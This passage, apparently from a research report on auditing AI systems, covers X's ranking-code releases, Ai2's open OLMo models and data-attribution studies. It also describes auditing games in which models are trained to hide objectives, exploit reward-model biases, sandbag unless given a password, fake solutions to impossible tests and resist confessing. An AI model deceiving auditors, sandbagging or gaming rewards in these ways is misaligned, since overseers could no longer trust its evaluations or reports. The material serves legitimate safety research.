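Grok can also label a post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is "used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used it to filter or rank posts. But when a certain logging option is on, the system records how many posts of each kind it has shown to each viewer. Musk had objected to party labels in 2023. Two and a half years later, X's public code contained more detailed political labels, again with the explanation that they were for metrics.

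Some filters do use other Grok labels, including one for spam, but X has not published the prompts or definitions behind those labels. Their names are a poor guide to what they cover. Bekavac and Mayer mention a "safety blocklist" in Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, that included the websites of the BBC and The New York Times.

Auditors can also mistake abandoned features in public code for current ones. The repository still contained parts of the 2023 system, which referred to 36 settings that were no longer defined. Some of these settings belonged to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who did not check whether the current product still ran this code could have accused X of using filters it had abandoned. The explicit boosts for paying subscribers were also inactive, although the ranking model still received each author's subscription status and could have learned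 to favour subscribers.

### The 2026 releases

In January 2026 X published a separate repository for a rewritten system. Musk had promised to update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land. The new system relies on a model adapted from Grok-1, which estimates the probability that a viewer will like a post, reply to it, block its author and so on. The description by X (2026) gives the formula for combining these estimates:

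score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Each *p* is the probability of one action, and each *w* is the value X gives that action. Actions such as blocking have negative values.

X did not publish the values in January, and they can reverse the order of a feed. For example, a viewer might have a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, but a 4% chance of liking post B and a 2% chance of replying to it. If likes and replies each count as 1, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.06. If a reply counts as 27, as in the 2023 figures, B ranks higher, with a score of 0.58 to A's 0.37.

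X said it had withheld the values "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The release also lacked the trained model and its data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said the release gave only a "pretense" of transparency. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz said researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

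X later supplied some of the missing parts. In May it added a small trained model, which let outsiders run the whole ranking process, though not with the full model. On 13 August, despite the security reasons it had given in January, it added the values for each action and the code for its filters, making the release 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as a like.

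This was an improvement, but narrower than what Musk had announced. In July, after criticism of how Grok handled users' code, he had pledged to open X's entire codebase "with no exceptions", as Mullick (2026) reported in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*. In a statement reproduced by Social Media Today, X described the August release as the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You timeline.

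Bekavac and Mayer's audit appeared in November 2026 but covers only the older repository, which X's help pages still referred to. The 13 gaps they found therefore can't be used to judge the August release.

### Published code and running code

A public repository does not prove that the company's servers run the published files. Even an honest release soon goes out of date. Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the first repository received only two substantial updates in the following three years. Grok's published prompts may also not include every instruction the model receives, because other software can add instructions before a request reaches it.

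Signed and reproducible builds would let outsiders verify more than they can from published code alone. If a build is reproducible, independent programmers can compile the public source code and confirm, by comparing short digital fingerprints, that they get exactly the same program as the company. A signature shows that the company approved that program, but neither a signature nor a reproducible build shows which program is on the server.

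Confirming that a server is running the public build requires attested hardware, the kind of chip that Cai and colleagues tested. The chip signs a fingerprint of whatever it has loaded, and anyone can compare this with the fingerprint of the public build. Apple uses a version of this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its phones. It publishes the server software for inspection, and a phone sends its data only to servers whose signed fingerprint matches a published version.

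This would be harder for X because it assembles a timeline from dozens of services. The fingerprints would have to cover the code, the live settings and the model's weights. Otherwise X could run exactly the program it published and still change a reply's value from 1 to 27.

Auditors need less cooperation to compare Grok's answers independently. They could put the same questions to the chatbot on X and to the programming interface with the published prompt, then apply the statistical tests used on hosts of open-weight models. A large difference would suggest an unpublished layer but would not identify it, and the interface might have hidden instructions of its own. The Times tested only the interface with the published prompt.

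An auditor could run the published ranking code and compare its output with the timeline a real user saw. The auditor would need that user's history, the full model and the pool of posts that X considered, which in the older system numbered about 1,700 each time someone opened the timeline. X now lets active users download the labels it has applied to their accounts and posts, but because those files come from X, they cannot independently confirm what X says.

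In his July 2026 pledge, Musk invited outside reviewers to verify that the public code matches what X runs, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Ten days later, X had named neither the auditors nor a procedure, IT之家 reported in *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026). According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, some researchers, whom X did not name, saw the ranking code before its August release, but reading the code would not have shown them whether X's servers run it.

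The EU's Digital Services Act may offer another route, since it gives approved researchers access to non-public data from very large platforms when they need it to study systemic risks. The Act does not mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer argue that it does not exclude it. They list what researchers should request, beginning with the live settings and the logs that show which parts of the system are active.

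## OLMo and the difference that open training data makes

DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders could not establish why the model gives official answers about Taiwan. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, publishes both for its OLMo models. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first release, in February 2024, which also included the code and measurements from the training run. These models are a good test of how much more outsiders can learn when a developer withholds almost nothing.

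### What Ai2 publishes

Ai2 released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025, with an update in December. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 and 32 billion weights and a release that covers every stage of training.

| What Ai2 published | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| About 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, and the 9 trillion from which Ai2 selected them | Search for a document, and see what Ai2 chose not to use |
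| Checkpoints from every stage | Find the stage at which a behaviour appeared |
| Post-training data, including accepted and rejected answers | See which answers the training encouraged |
| Training code and logs | Repeat a stage with one thing changed |

The newest release, described in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026), is a set of five smaller models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, along with their data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2 modelled the set on Pythia, a fully open family from 2023 that many researchers have used to study how models memorise text and gain new abilities. Pythia is now outdated, and its largest model does about as well as chance on a standard test of general knowledge. Ai2 released the Olmicro models without post-training, so Olmo 3 remains more useful for studying how a developer tunes answers.

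Checkpoints alone allow some quick investigations. Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, can teach a model to care about pleasing its grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by vigji, who was taking a course at the time, compared Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find this effect.

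### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

OLMoTrace is a public tool that searches a model's training data for passages that also appear in its answers. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) used it to search the 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train one OLMo 2 model. For answers averaging 458 tokens, the main part of the search took 4.46 seconds.

The speed comes from an index called a suffix array, which Ai2 prepares in advance. For every position in the training text, the index has an entry consisting of all the text from that position onwards, and the entries are sorted alphabetically. For the text "the cat sat down", the entries are "cat sat down", "down", "sat down" and "the cat sat down". To look up a phrase, the program checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42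 steps.

The index also helps when the phrase is missing. A search for "cat sat up" ends between "cat sat down" and "down". The first of these neighbours shares two words with the phrase, so the longest match is "cat sat". OLMoTrace uses this in five steps:

1. It looks up the answer from each word onwards, which gives the longest match that starts at that word. It discards matches that run past the end of a sentence or lie inside longer matches.
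2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match. A low result means that the match is long, contains rare words, or both. It keeps the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining match.
4. It merges matches that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words fit the whole conversation.

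In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. Part of its answer calculated how many ways there are to choose four things from ten:

10! / (4! × (10 − 4)!) = 210

OLMoTrace found this line, in identical notation, in a document in the post-training data. The model may have learned the calculation from that document. But the formula is in many textbooks, and a model that had never seen the document might have written the same line. The match also covers only one step of the solution.

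Liu and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as a cause of the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is less careful. In its example, an answer about the singer Celine Dion matches retrieved documents on her birthplace and her 1988 Eurovision win, and the paper describes the process as attributing memorised content. Many web pages give those facts in similar words, so the retrieved documents may have contributed very little to the answer.

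OLMoTrace can also miss a real source, because it finds only exact copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method at ranking the true source first. It can similarly miss the source of political slant, since a model can favour one side through its choice of facts without copying a phrase. The tool would suit R1's stock phrases about Taiwan better, but it needs the training data, which DeepSeek has not released.

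### Retraining as a test of cause

Researchers can test whether certain training examples caused a behaviour by removing them, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour changes. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models and sells tools based on its research.

Researchers studied the preference stage of OLMo 2's post-training, in which the model sees two answers to each prompt and learns to favour the accepted one. Before this stage, the 7-billion-weight model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Without that instruction, it still refused.

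Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints differed. They fed both answers to the earlier checkpoint, recorded its activations, and subtracted those for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. The average difference, *b*, represents the change in behaviour. They did the same for each of the 378,000 pairs in the preference data, subtracting the rejected answer from the accepted one to get *d*. They then measured how closely the two directions agree:

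similarity = (*b* · *d*) / (|*b*| |*d*|)

A value of 1 means a pair pushes the model in exactly the direction of the new behaviour, and −1 means it pushes the opposite way. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused, so the labels on many of these pairs seemed to be swapped.

The researchers then changed the data and repeated the preference stage:

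| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swapping the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Removing answers written by four of the 20 AI models that Ai2 had used | 84% |

Swapping the labels slightly lowered the model's mathematics score, but the other two changes did not. An AI judge counted the harmful answers to 120 prompts that the researchers had not used to find *b*.

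This is stronger evidence of cause than anyone has for R1's censorship. With only the final weights, an outsider could have found that a word limit weakens refusals, but not that mislabelled pairs were responsible. Leon Bergen of Goodfire told Ai2 that with the whole process open, the team "didn't have to guess" which part produced an effect. The results also suggest that the weakened refusals were an accident, because other pairs in the same data taught the model to refuse similar requests.

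Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* tried to predict the side effects of Olmo 3's preference data before training on it. The company predicted that the data would make models invent web links on sensitive subjects and flatter people who asked nonsensical questions about physics. It also found a group of examples that encouraged fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which few people would think to test for in a finished model. To check the method, Goodfire planted examples that made a model mention goblins in about half its answers, then found those examples and removed the effect.

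Goodfire located examples that encouraged the invented links and the flattery, but it could not fully remove either. It is also building the method into a product, so it has an interest in the results. Anyone can still check the OLMo work, because Ai2's data and checkpoints are public.

### When removing the data changes little

Researchers have had less success tracing political leanings. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to trace seven behaviours in Olmo 3, including a liberal lean, answers favourable to the Chinese Communist Party, and a habit of telling users their feelings are valid. To save money, they used about 25,000 examples, roughly 1% of one post-training set, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of changing all its weights.

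They ranked the examples with several methods, including an AI judge and comparisons of activations, then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Even deleting every bold marker from the data did not reduce how often the model used bold type.

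Refusals were the exception, because the researchers could reduce them by removing the examples they had identified and restore them by adding the examples back. This gives some outside support to Goodfire's finding that specific examples can determine what a model refuses.

The methods also worked in a test where Rosser and Lee knew the cause of the misbehaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more generally, with 6,000 harmless ones. The AI judge found 97% of the risky examples, and removing the examples it selected reduced the misbehaviour from 18.7% of answers to none. Failing to spot the right examples is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the poor results on other behaviours.

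Training on coding problems alone also produced the liberal lean. Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo 3 had already learned many of these behaviours from earlier data, and that almost any training as an assistant brings them out. If so, outsiders could read every example in the post-training data without finding one that explains the lean. However, the study used a scaled-down version of the training, and the full version might produce different results.

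Which model wrote the training examples can matter more than their content. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced quirks in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date, largely to the "teacher" model that had written Gemini's training answers. For a small set of prompts, having another model write the answers removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda also supervised Rosser and Lee's work, so the two results are not fully independent. Both suggest that a useful release should include each answer and record which model wrote it.

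### Inferring what Qwen2.5 had read

Alibaba released the weights of Qwen2.5 but not its training data. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the model's mathematics, and found that its scores on standard tests rose even when they gave rewards at random. Meta's Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the test questions were in Qwen2.5's training data. They gave the model the first 60% of each question and checked whether it could reproduce the rest word for word. In one example they gave it only the first 40%, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5 completed the question exactly, with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama generated a different question.

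| Test | Questions | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests are newer than the model, so it could not have seen their questions. Skill at mathematics might help a model guess how a question ends, but it cannot easily explain why Qwen2.5 produced 273 exact endings on MATH-500 and none on the new tests. This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 trained on at least some of the older questions. Its scores on the older tests therefore overstate how well it can solve new problems.

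Wu and colleagues also tested whether memorised questions explained the effect of random rewards. They trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had worked mainly because of contamination, meaning that the training data contained test questions. Shao and colleagues had instead proposed that the training brings out useful habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Wu and colleagues replied that the model's answers stayed much closer to its original ones on MATH-500 than on the new problems, as one would expect if it were recalling solutions. But the new problems were long arithmetic, which differs from MATH-500's written questions in many other ways, so the experiment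 supports contamination as a cause without ruling out that Qwen's habits contributed.

The open weights let researchers give the model unfinished questions without the usual chat formatting and retrain it with rewards of their choice. But they could not find the documents, learn when Alibaba had added them, or see what it had done to keep test questions out. GitHub hosts many of these questions with their solutions, and Wu and colleagues note that such material is hard to remove from a large collection of web pages. It is therefore plausible that Alibaba included the questions by accident, and nothing in the study shows that it did so deliberately.

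An outsider could search Olmo 3's training data directly for a test question, though the search might miss a reworded copy. Ai2 also publishes the code it uses to remove test questions. For its reinforcement learning experiments, it removed any test questions that overlapped with the earlier training text, so that researchers could study the effect of rewards without that overlap.

### Whether open source AI must include the data

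The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, has also published one for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. Releasing the weights alone is not enough, because the developer must also release the training code and, where the law allows, the training data. If the law prevents the developer from releasing the data, it may instead give full details, such as where the data came from and how it was cleaned. The organisation considers intermediate checkpoints "nice to have".

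The European Open Source AI Index, a database that assesses how open AI models are, takes a stricter view. In a guide for the index, Blankvoort (2025) argues that any model described as open must come with its data. One practical reason for the exception is that a hospital usually cannot publish patients' records. A strict rule would deny the label to a model trained on those records, however much else the hospital released.

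For detecting tuning, though, a description of the training data is a poor substitute for the data itself. Goodfire could have learned from a description that 20 models wrote the answers in OLMo 2's preference data, but not which pairs had the wrong labels. OLMoTrace also couldn't work from a description, because it searches the training text itself.

Few developers meet either standard. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) classed three organisations that promote open AI as "mostly open": Ai2, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. Nine others, including Alibaba, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI, were "mostly closed". Ettinger and colleagues also list Marin, Apertus and LLM360 as fully open efforts.

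Mistral cited competition when it withheld its data, but developers also have legal reasons to do so. Atkinson, who was a lawyer at Ai2 until January 2025, argues that open datasets can spread copyrighted and personal material, and that it cannot be deleted afterwards. Publishing data also gives critics and courts evidence. Blankvoort cites LAION-5B, a public dataset behind many image generators, as an example of successful oversight. Stanford researchers found links to images of child abuse in it, which they could not have done with a private dataset. A developer worried about its own data might conclude that secrecy is safer.

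Atkinson opposes general legal exemptions for open models but would protect nonprofit research under strict conditions, including that only verified researchers at nonprofit institutions have access. This would reduce the harm from publication while still allowing some audits. Goodfire would presumably not qualify because it is a company.

### What open data cannot settle cheaply

Nobody can read all of a model's training data. Reading the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would take a century at one document per second. Researchers therefore have to sample the data or use software to choose what they read.

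Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech studied where Olmo 3 learned to reason about people's feelings and intentions. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, they sampled 5.68 million of about 1.26 billion training documents and estimated how much each had influenced the model's answers. Literature, customer support and other writing rich in dialogue had an unusually strong influence. When the researchers made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its social reasoning was worse than when it unlearned other literary documents chosen at random.

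*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) calls this "partial causal validation". Unlearning is meant to undo a document's effect after training, but it may damage other abilities. Training a new model without the documents would be a cleaner test but far more expensive.

Training and evaluating the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour. Post-training took only about nine of those days, so a small company could afford tests like Goodfire's, especially on a smaller model. Testing whether a group of pretraining documents caused a behaviour could mean repeating the other 47 days, at a cost of about $2.3 million. The smallest Olmicro model takes about a day to pretrain on one eight-chip machine, but it may be too small to show the behaviour.

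Fully open models also trail the strongest ones. The updated Olmo 3 competes well with models of its size. It scored 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 70.9% for Qwen3 32B, though it scored only 57.5% on hard science questions, compared with Qwen's 67.3%. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many weights as Olmo 3. Researchers can use Olmo 3 to learn how training data produces a refusal or a slant in general, but not to find out which examples Moonshot or DeepSeek used.

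Even with a full release, outsiders have to trust that the developer published everything it used. They could partly check this by resuming training from one checkpoint with the published data and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. However, rounding differences between computers would usually prevent an exact match, and a few missing examples might go unnoticed. In Naseh and colleagues' experiment, 30 examples were enough to spread censorship.

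## Experiments in which auditors search for planted behaviour

When auditors find nothing wrong with a released model, nobody can tell whether the model is clean or the auditors missed something. To avoid this problem, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Since the researchers know the right answer, they can give auditors different kinds of access and measure how much each one helps.

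### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams of people investigate it. According to *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, the objective was to exploit biases in reward models while hiding that it was doing so. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) A reward model scores answers during post-training, as a cheap substitute for human raters. If it overrates answers with some irrelevant feature, the model being trained can earn high scores by adding that feature instead of answering well.

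Anthropic later repeated the same three-stage training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released the weights and data. The first stage used invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, and the second used examples of a model exploiting those biases. The third was preference training that favoured answers in which the model did not disclose what it was doing.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the objective. Four teams are too few to give a useful success rate. Even if they were a random sample of auditors, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

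Anthropic therefore replayed the game with AI agents, which can start again without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search the model's training data and use interpretability tools, which turn the model's activations into readable form. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it settled on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic used the same game to develop and test the agents, so the rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

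The agents' success depended on the interpretability tools and on being able to search the training data by meaning. The search makes the result hard to apply to ordinary open-weight models. The training data included documents that described the biases in plain words, so an auditor who found the right ones could read what the model had learned. Nobody outside DeepSeek or Alibaba can search the data behind R1 or Qwen. The experiment is closer to an audit of OLMo, whose training data is public, but even that data is unlikely to contain a written description of each slant.

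Access to training data also helped in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Auditors who tested the model's outputs missed a planted loyalty unless they knew whom the model favoured, while an AI monitor that read the training examples flagged many of the planted ones.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool for auditors who have only a model's weights. The researchers took several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known planted behaviours and trained a single small set of additional weights, the adapter, to make each version describe its own behaviour. When they attached the adapter to the public copy of the game's model, its answers revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without the adapter. The answers never stated the objective that connected the biases, so an auditor would still have had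 to work it out.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others are narrower, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

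Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 behaved that way, then told these models that they were PRISM-4. Next they trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Before this step, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts. The stronger method reduced this to about 2%.

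The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and an AI judge counted a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 set-ups, including these six:

| Extra tool | Success rate | Access an auditor needs |
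|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | Chat |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% | Chat |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% | Control over the whole input |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% | Control over the whole input |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 51.6% | Control over how an answer begins |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% | Weights |

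In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model also wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat.

White-box tools did not consistently beat behavioural ones. With the weaker concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents but made little difference on models trained on conversations. With the stronger concealment, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

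Open weights are still useful to auditors. In this experiment, they helped more by letting auditors run the model in unusual ways than by letting them look inside it. Sheshadri and colleagues call the three best techniques "black-box" because they don't involve the model's activations, but many companies don't offer them for closed models. A typical chat interface adds the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, so an outsider cannot remove them or have the model write the user's part. Rager and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and xAI also did not let outsiders write the start of an answer. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do all three.

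Raw text has an advantage partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. Models trained on documents about themselves tend to reproduce them when given a document to continue, and the technique succeeded on these models more than 80% of the time. On models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

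### Why a good tool may not help

Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not help the agent, partly because it often did not use them. It never tried raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could have, which is why a second model that used the technique automatically helped so much.

Tools can also mislead an auditor. Models altered to be more honest often gave false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating. When the agent had Petri's transcripts, it asked the model only about a third as many questions of its own. It identified the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts and 17 of 64 without them. But it identified the model with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 of 64 without them.

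Relevant evidence does not always lead an auditor to the right explanation. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. An interpretability tool found features related to competitive programming, but the auditing agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the faked solutions.

White-box tools could help a great deal when the agent did follow up a clue. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder (which breaks activations down into simpler features) and 14 with activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in words). But it did slightly better, with 15, when a second model wrote prompts for raw text. A more capable agent than Haiku, or a person, might make better use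 of all these tools.

The introspection adapter has since become the strongest white-box tool on these models. In Shenoy and colleagues' tests, the same agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. The next-best tool of any kind reached 53% in those tests, but Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for raw text, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

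All these success rates overstate how well an auditor would do on a real model. Someone who makes ten guesses about a real model has no judge to pick out the right one. Every model in the set also has a planted behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

### Models that hide what they can do

The UK AI Security Institute included clean models in a game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability and could make testers underestimate how dangerous it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were clean. The team also gave some of the models distracting habits, such as using double negatives.

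A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. This result gives no reason to rely on the methods, though it doesn't show that they are worse than guessing, since someone who flipped a coin for each model would do at least this badly about 19% of the time.

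White-box access helped somewhat. A probe correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but probes also reacted to distracting behaviour in models that were not sandbagging, and the team found it hard to know when to trust the probes.

The team then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability, which exposed the one the team had missed. But the training also improved some models that were not sandbagging, and the team's final score was still two out of five.

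Training is therefore more useful for undoing sandbagging than for proving it. An outsider can measure an open-weight model's capability by training it on a few correct answers and testing it again, without establishing whether it was sandbagging. This may work less well on a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals than on one with a simple password lock, which may be unusually easy to undo. Taylor and colleagues also note that their game had only one team of auditors, and that accidental sandbagging might be easier to find because the models in the game were deliberately trained to deceive the auditors.

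When Shenoy and colleagues later attached their adapter to the two sandbagging models, 33.0% of the answers described some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that do not sandbag. The difference is a useful warning sign, though the answers did not describe what these models actually did.

Concealment can also leave traces in a model's writing on other subjects. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) made models hide what they knew about one subject, such as athletes or wars, and then write short stories about something else. They used a small classifier to predict from the stories whether each model was hiding knowledge. It was right about 98% of the time when the researchers had trained the concealment into the weights, but 63% of the time when they had only put an instruction in the prompt.

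Larger models concealed information better, but only when a prompt told them to. The classifier did no better than chance on Llama 3 70B and three OpenAI models, even after training on stories from the same model. When models were trained to conceal information, the concealment remained easy to detect in every Qwen3 model tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights.

The training had also made the models' writing less fluent and more repetitive, which probably exposed them. The British team avoided such obvious signs by training its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers, and its opponents could not reliably identify them from their outputs. The 98% therefore measures how easy it is to detect crude training.

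Ashok and colleagues conclude that developers should release their weights to auditors. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the prompt that tells it to hide something, so they don't need to detect the concealment.

### Traces of narrow training

An auditor who has two sets of weights can look for differences between them instead of guessing what behaviour might be hidden in a model. In the simplest version, the auditor compares a model before and after additional training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* with 33 models that researchers had trained for narrow purposes, such as treating false facts about baking as true or giving risky financial advice.

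They ran both versions on the beginnings of 10,000 unrelated web passages and calculated the average difference in activations at a middle layer:

*d* = average of (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

Here *h*₁ is the activations of the retrained model and *h*₀ those of the original, at the same position in the same text. The researchers used a standard tool to find the words that the difference *d* most resembled. They also added a multiple of *d* to the model's activations as it generated text. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training data containing only number sequences. For this model, the words included "cat" and "kitty", and adding the difference to its activations changed a joke about a barista into one about cats.

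An AI agent given these results and allowed five further questions identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results managed 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. This is the largest benefit of white-box access in any of these experiments, but the auditor also needs the original model, and the training must be narrow. The researchers found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. When they mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose.

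### Features that separate Chinese and American models

Comparing models from different developers is harder, because two models may represent the same idea with completely different activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed this by training a separate network to describe both models' activations as combinations of learned features. They reserved some features for each model and let the models share the rest:

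Model A's activations ≈ features only for A + shared features

Model B's activations ≈ features only for B + shared features

The network adjusts the features to make both descriptions as accurate as possible. If one model has an internal pattern that the other lacks, the network should put it among that model's own features.

The researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One feature specific to Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda, and weakening it got Qwen to answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. Strengthening a Llama feature for American exceptionalism made Llama assert that the United States was superior. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

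A second comparison found a similar Communist Party feature in a Qwen model distilled from R1, and a feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that made it refuse requests for copyrighted text. Strengthening the copyright feature made gpt-oss-20b refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The search was only partly blind. The researchers filtered the features for potentially worrying ones, and earlier work, including Rager and colleagues' list of forbidden topics, had led them to expect political alignment. They had not expected the copyright feature, so finding it is better evidence that the method can reveal something new.

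The method also produced many false leads, since most features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The main Communist Party feature appeared every time the researchers trained the network, but narrower ones, such as those for Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only some runs. A slant that both models share would probably end up among the shared features, where nobody would look for it. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether deliberate training or accidents of the data produced the features.

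### Matching activations to expose hidden behaviour

A third kind of comparison aims to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger or its effect. In Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the auditor takes a suspect model and a public model that is presumably clean. The auditor runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, records its activations, and trains the clean model to reproduce them. The training minimises this loss:

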